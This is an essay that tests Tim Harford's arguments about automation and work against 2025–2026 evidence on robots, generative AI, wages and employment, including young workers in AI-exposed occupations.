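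The decoupling of wages from productivity can be reconciled with Harford's 2015 argument that productivity was growing too slowly for robots to be taking many jobs, because wages can lag behind even slow productivity growth. But the slowdown in American family incomes that Friedman describes began in the 1970s, long before the Kiva and Baxter robots, so recent robots cannot have started it.

Harford himself worried that the jobs left for people might be worse. Technology, he wrote, "seems to be making more progress at thinking than doing". He borrowed an example from Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*: robots could land aeroplanes and trade shares but could not clean toilets. If computers are better at deciding what to do and people are better at taking things off shelves, a company can use computers to direct its workers.

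The Jennifer Unit is a headset that tells warehouse workers what to collect, one small step at a time. A computer works out the instructions, so the worker does not need to plan a route or remember an order. A worker who needs 19 identical items is told to pick five, five, five and then four, because people make fewer mistakes that way than when they count to 19. Harford later contrasted the headset with the spreadsheet, and returned to the comparison in *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025). He argued that the spreadsheet took the dullest tasks out of a demanding job, while the headset took the last slightly interesting task out of a dull one. A count of jobs would not show either change.

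### Are machines still better at thinking than doing?

By late 2026 robots had become much better at physical tasks. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than earlier models, with movements 20 to 30 per cent faster. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked up loose metal brackets, sorted them and put them in the right containers with 96 per cent success.

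That is close to the work Harford thought people would keep. But the demonstration is a proof of concept with one kind of part, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs somebody nearby. DeepMind's previous model, released in July, could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, but according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it was still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

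Robots already do some warehouse jobs on a commercial scale. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). But boxes are easier for robots than the soft parcels and unfamiliar products that make up much of what human pickers handle.

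Robots also need to be durable, and a demonstration can easily hide that they are not. *仓库里的机器人工友AI比重提升了，但还无法连续上夜班* (吕, 2026), a report from a logistics trade fair for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described warehouse robots that could not yet work consecutive night shifts. Zhu Xiaoping, a vice-president at a robot maker, said that some robots now matched or nearly matched a person's hourly rate at feeding parcels onto a sorting line, but that some might give out after about six hours. Buyers commonly ask for robotic hands that last 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six to twelve weeks of continuous work, but many of the most dexterous hands wear out within a few weeks or months. Most customers were therefore running trials rather than placing large orders, although Zhu expected parcel-feeding robots to spread more widely within about six months.

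Harford has been right so far about relative speed. In 2017 he joked that algorithms could not yet write feature articles about technology and economics. Generative AI now writes them in seconds, while a robot that can pick goods all week without breaking down is still hard to buy. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the founders of Dexory, which makes a 60-foot warehouse robot, said physical AI was "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because it lacked data. The number is not a measurement, but the explanation is plausible, because people have written down an enormous amount of what they think but recorded far less of what they do with their hands.

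People keep the headset job because they are cheaper and more reliable than robots, but that may not last. A picker who follows the Jennifer Unit already does work that a computer has divided into simple, separate movements, so a company with a capable robot would have little to redesign. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

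## How does Harford apply these precedents to AI, and do they fit?

Harford expects AI to take over some of the tasks within jobs, much as the spreadsheet did, and employment figures up to August 2026 are broadly consistent with this. The precedents are a weaker guide to what comes later. When spreadsheets took over accountants' arithmetic, accountants could move to work that computers could not do, but AI may be able to do that work too.

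### Going the way of the horse

Around the start of 2020, in *Will the 2020s be the decade that the robots finally come for our jobs?*, Harford asked whether machines might replace large numbers of workers, as they had replaced horses. He answered with a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than jobs, and that routine tasks, which follow rules somebody can write down, are most at risk. Computers can therefore do skilled but routine work such as recalculating a spreadsheet, while cleaning a toilet is hard to automate because it is not routine, though it takes little skill.

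Harford accepted that people who add up figures for a living are in the horse's position, because no wage is low enough for them to compete with a computer. Accountants survived because adding up was only part of their job.

For a long time horses survived in much the same way. In *Horses*, a short talk about AI, Andy Jones recalls that engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for 200 years, and that horses were unaffected for the first 120. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* adds that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railways had completely displaced horses from some tasks, but people had found other work for them.

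Somebody writing in 1900 could therefore have pointed out that horses had worked alongside engines for two centuries and had more work than ever. Harford's evidence about people is of the same kind, so it cannot rule out a similar collapse in demand for their work. The better reason for optimism is that horses were useful for little except their strength, whereas people can do many different things. Whether the comparison holds depends on how many of those things computers can learn to do cheaply.

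Harford saw that computers were catching up with people. On a test of answering questions about pictures, people scored 81 per cent, while computers had improved from 55 per cent in 2016 to 75 per cent by summer 2019. He concluded that machines would not take all the jobs in the 2020s, but that the reorganisation of work would be "wrenching" and would leave some people permanently unable to contribute economically as they had hoped. He also thought that political institutions would probably fail to adapt. This was much gloomier than his 2015 advice, which was simply to adapt.

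Harford (2020) also reviewed *A World Without Work* by Daniel Susskind, a critic of the 2003 study. In the review, *Book of the Week 1*, he reported Susskind's argument that the line between routine and non-routine tasks was breaking down. Computers could now translate and analyse legal documents, tasks that hardly seem routine. In an academic paper, Susskind points out that Autor, Levy and Murnane had thought driving a car could not readily be automated.

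Autor now accepts much of this. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain that programmers once had to specify every step of a task in advance. Computers therefore couldn't do things like recognise a friend's face in a baby photograph, which people can do but can't write down rules for. Modern AI learns from examples instead, so a task no longer has to be routine for a machine to take it over. Nonroutine work therefore protects workers much less than the 2003 study suggested.

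### What the spreadsheet can teach

In early 2024 Harford drew lessons for generative AI from the birth of the spreadsheet, and his readers disagreed about what they were. ArnoldIT's *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (2024) took the main lesson to be that AI would probably create jobs. Office Watch's *Spreadsheets are a warning about the future of AI* emphasised the danger. Spreadsheets let non-accountants build plans and models, often without understanding or checking them, which led to many mistakes. Both readings could be right, because people will do more analysis, good and bad, when software makes it easier.

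Generative AI resembles the spreadsheet in being a cheap tool that spreads to people with no specialist training. The comparison works less well for what the specialists do next, because the spreadsheet left accountants to choose the assumptions and scenarios, and generative AI can suggest those as well. A spreadsheet adds up correctly whatever figures it contains, so most mistakes come from the person who built it, whereas a chatbot can invent a figure that somebody who knows the subject has to notice.

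### The accounting clerk and the inventory clerk

In July 2025 Harford discussed a suggestion by his Financial Times colleague Martin Wolf that gardener was probably the safest job in the world. The next morning the newspaper ran an article about weeding robots and laser scarecrows. Harford was not very worried for gardeners, who also diagnose pests, design gardens and deal with difficult clients. He thought the job would change rather than disappear, and he wanted to know whether people would like what it became.

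For an answer he turned to Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), which compares two occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Computers took over the routine calculations in both jobs, so most economic theories would predict similar results. What happened between 1980 and 2018 was quite different:

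| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly wage in 1980 | Real hourly wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more than accounting clerks in 1980. By 2018 the accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, because splitting the tasks up is often inefficient. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. People who can do the harder tasks can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round, so the hardest remaining task determines who can do the job.

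Calculations had been the hardest part of an inventory clerk's job. Once computers did them, the clerks were left with counting and stocking shelves, which almost anybody can do. More people could take the job, so employment rose and wages fell. For accounting clerks, calculations had been among the easier tasks. The remaining work was solving problems that required specialised knowledge, so fewer people qualified and those who did could earn more.

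In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, Harford reported what happened to wages but not to the number of jobs, an important omission in a column about job safety. Accounting clerks got more interesting work and higher pay, but almost a third of their jobs disappeared. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled. On this evidence, workers whose jobs are about to require more expertise can expect a pay rise only if they can stay in the occupation.

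Demand may also have played a part. In a footnote, Autor and Thompson accept that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which is Bessen's point about full wardrobes. The growth of Amazon and other online shops must have created many of the new inventory jobs.

The two clerks are an illustration, and the main evidence comes from 303 American occupations. Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task required from official job descriptions, counting rare and specialised words as a sign of expert work, and compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018. When the expertise required by an occupation rose by one standard deviation, roughly three quarters of the gap between a proofreader and an electrician, its wages rose by about 18 per cent. A rise in expertise a tenth as large went with about 5 per cent fewer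 jobs over a decade, relative to other occupations.

The evidence is stronger for wages than for jobs. Autor and Thompson also estimated how much expertise each occupation would gain or lose if computers took all its routine tasks, then compared this with what happened to its wages and employment. Wages moved as expected, but there was no clear effect on employment until they excluded four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. Changes in expertise also explained only about 4 per cent of the differences in wage growth that remained after they allowed for occupation type and number of tasks, so the pattern holds on average but is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to any one job.

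Harford turned the theory into a question workers can ask themselves: will AI do the most skilled part of the job, or the low-skilled part they have never managed to get rid of? He likes using AI to come up with ideas for role-playing games because it gets him to the table with his friends sooner. An administrator who occasionally gets an hour of creative brainstorming may be less pleased to lose that hour. He suggested that a gardener could use an AI that writes emails to clients who sit at desks all day.

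### Junior and senior programmers

Two people in the same occupation, such as programming, can give different answers to Harford's question. A senior engineer designs systems and solves difficult problems, but also spends time looking up syntax and writing standard code. Autor and Thompson argue that AI removes these easier tasks, so the engineer can spend more time on design and pay should rise.

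A junior engineer's main skill is writing code that works, and AI now does this faster and more cheaply. Someone still has to know what to build and describe it clearly, but people without much technical training can do that too. Autor and Thompson therefore expect entry-level pay to fall, while the number of people doing such work could increase.

If firms stop paying beginners to write simple code, it is unclear where senior engineers will come from. Autor and Thompson point out that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. They expect new forms of training to appear, like apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators. But a firm that trains beginners may lose them to a rival that does not, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

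The same problem exists well beyond programming. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people using AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he ran it. He had told a journalist that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working towards them. Many of his friends and former colleagues objected. Furman does not insist that he is right, and he distinguishes between reproducing the council's past work and deciding what it should do in future. But economic advice takes far more expertise than adding up columns. If he is even roughly right, AI can do both the easy part of that job and much of the expert part, so Harford's question about which part it does is not much help here.

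### Working harder with AI

In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, Harford (2026) turned from pay to working hours. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied how technology workers used generative AI. The workers felt far more capable while using it, but looking back on their work as a whole, they described being busier and less able to switch off. They took on tasks colleagues used to do, started small jobs during their breaks and kept several going at once.

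Economic theory allows for this. Harford imagined a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. The programmer can now afford to stop early (the income effect), but each extra hour earns five times as much, which is a reason to carry on (the substitution effect). Theory alone is not enough to establish which effect is stronger. Harford had used the same two effects in 2015 to explain why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never arrived.

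Harford also suggested reasons why programmers might work especially hard in 2026. They may want to sell code while people still pay for it, just as alchemists who had just learned to make gold would sell as much as possible before everybody else learned too. Programmers with salaried jobs may fear that their employer will soon keep only one in ten of them, and try to outdo their colleagues. In either case they would be working long hours because they might lose work, so how busy they are is not good evidence that programming jobs are safe.

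His historical examples were PowerPoint, email and the photocopier. Highly paid professionals began to make their own slides and did it badly. Email made messages so easy to send that people sent far too many. Students could copy articles much faster but could not read them any faster. Each tool greatly improved productivity on a narrow measure while distracting people from the work that mattered.

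Research on programmers suggests the same. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same group of programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be the equivalent of bad slides, or nobody may have tested it yet.

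In all of Harford's comparisons, a person becomes the bottleneck, because someone still has to read the photocopied article or open the email. AI can read articles, answer emails and test code, so the bottleneck may not last as long as it did with older tools. For now, people still check much of the work, and Harford would like to see AI make the work easier to share. The economist Claudia Goldin calls jobs "greedy" when they pay disproportionately well for long hours and constant availability. Pharmacists are also well paid, but their computer systems let them go home and leave the work to an equally qualified colleague. AI agents could help people in other professions hand over work in the same way, though Harford thought Silicon Valley was more interested in brilliant individuals directing many agents.

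### If AI can do the next job too

The most serious objection to these precedents is that earlier machines left people other work to do. Weavers' grandchildren could work in offices because looms could not read or write. A machine that learns any task from examples might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, recently predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026) reports that Lin thinks AI may be as good as leading specialists in nearly every subject by about the end of 2027.

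Autor and Thompson's theory is little help here, because it assumes that every occupation includes some simple tasks that no machine can do. They had to leave bank tellers out of one test because they had classified all of a teller's tasks as routine, so removing those tasks would have left no job to measure.

The usual reply is that people cannot foresee future jobs. Polemic Paine, a pseudonymous blogger, notes that about nine out of ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and that fewer than one in fifty do now. A farmer in 1790 who learned this would have expected mass idleness and would not have foreseen jobs such as dog grooming and iPhone repair. Autor and Thompson add that about 60 per cent of employed Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and others which found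 that new kinds of work also pay better, because few people yet have the expertise to do them.

This is good evidence that people will always want new things, but it does not establish that people will provide them. Farmers' descendants could make a living grooming dogs because tractors cannot do that work. If an AI system can acquire new expertise in a few weeks, that expertise will not be scarce for long.

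A better reply is that we may still need people to decide what AI should do and to judge the results. That would preserve some jobs, but perhaps not many or for long. In chess, a person and a computer working together could for a time beat either one alone, but computers then improved so much that the person no longer helped.

Unlike horses, people also have votes and property. If machines did all the work, voters could demand a share of the proceeds, and Autor and Thompson propose giving everybody a stake in productive assets from birth. But they fear that a democracy might not survive for long if most citizens appeared to be claimants rather than contributors. In 2020 Harford had the same worry about political institutions, and it seems a better reason for concern than any forecast of how many jobs will disappear. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work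 in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

### Jobs and productivity so far

The United States has not seen mass unemployment from AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study of American payroll records in August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The lack of widespread displacement is consistent with Harford's long-standing claim that technology changes jobs without abolishing work. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, complains that people in the technology industry take displacement on faith. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes the same distinction Harford made in 2020, that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

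Harford's 2015 productivity test requires figures for output per hour across the whole economy, and the research on programmers shows why a narrower measure is not enough. Counting lines of code would show a huge boom, while counting software releases suggests a much smaller one. National productivity could also rise only modestly even if a few occupations changed a great deal.

Young workers have done worse. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is now 19 per cent below that of their peers in less exposed ones, compared with 13 per cent a year earlier, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. A 15 per cent fall in employment in the exposed occupations and a 5 per cent rise in the others would produce a gap of that size, so the figure does not mean that 19 per cent of these young workers have lost their jobs.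 SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that the decline is clearest among young software developers and customer service staff, while the number of older workers in those two occupations has held steady or grown.

This fits what Harford called the neo-Luddite view, in which total employment holds up while particular groups lose their livelihoods. It also fits his 2020 forecast of a wrenching reorganisation, although nobody can tell yet whether the young people affected will be shut out permanently. It is harder to reconcile with Autor and Thompson's idea that cheaper coding might bring more people into junior programming jobs. Those people may be arriving under other job titles, or employers may need fewer beginners because AI has taken over so many of the tasks beginners did.

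AI may not be the main cause. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports, and others pointed to technology firms' excessive hiring during the pandemic. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, attributes the trouble to a labour market in which employers are neither hiring nor firing much. That would hurt young people most, since they are looking for a first job, but it does not easily explain why they have done so much worse in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that "whatever it is, it's not going away", which describes the gap's persistence but not its cause. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain since 2022, but interest rates were rising there too.
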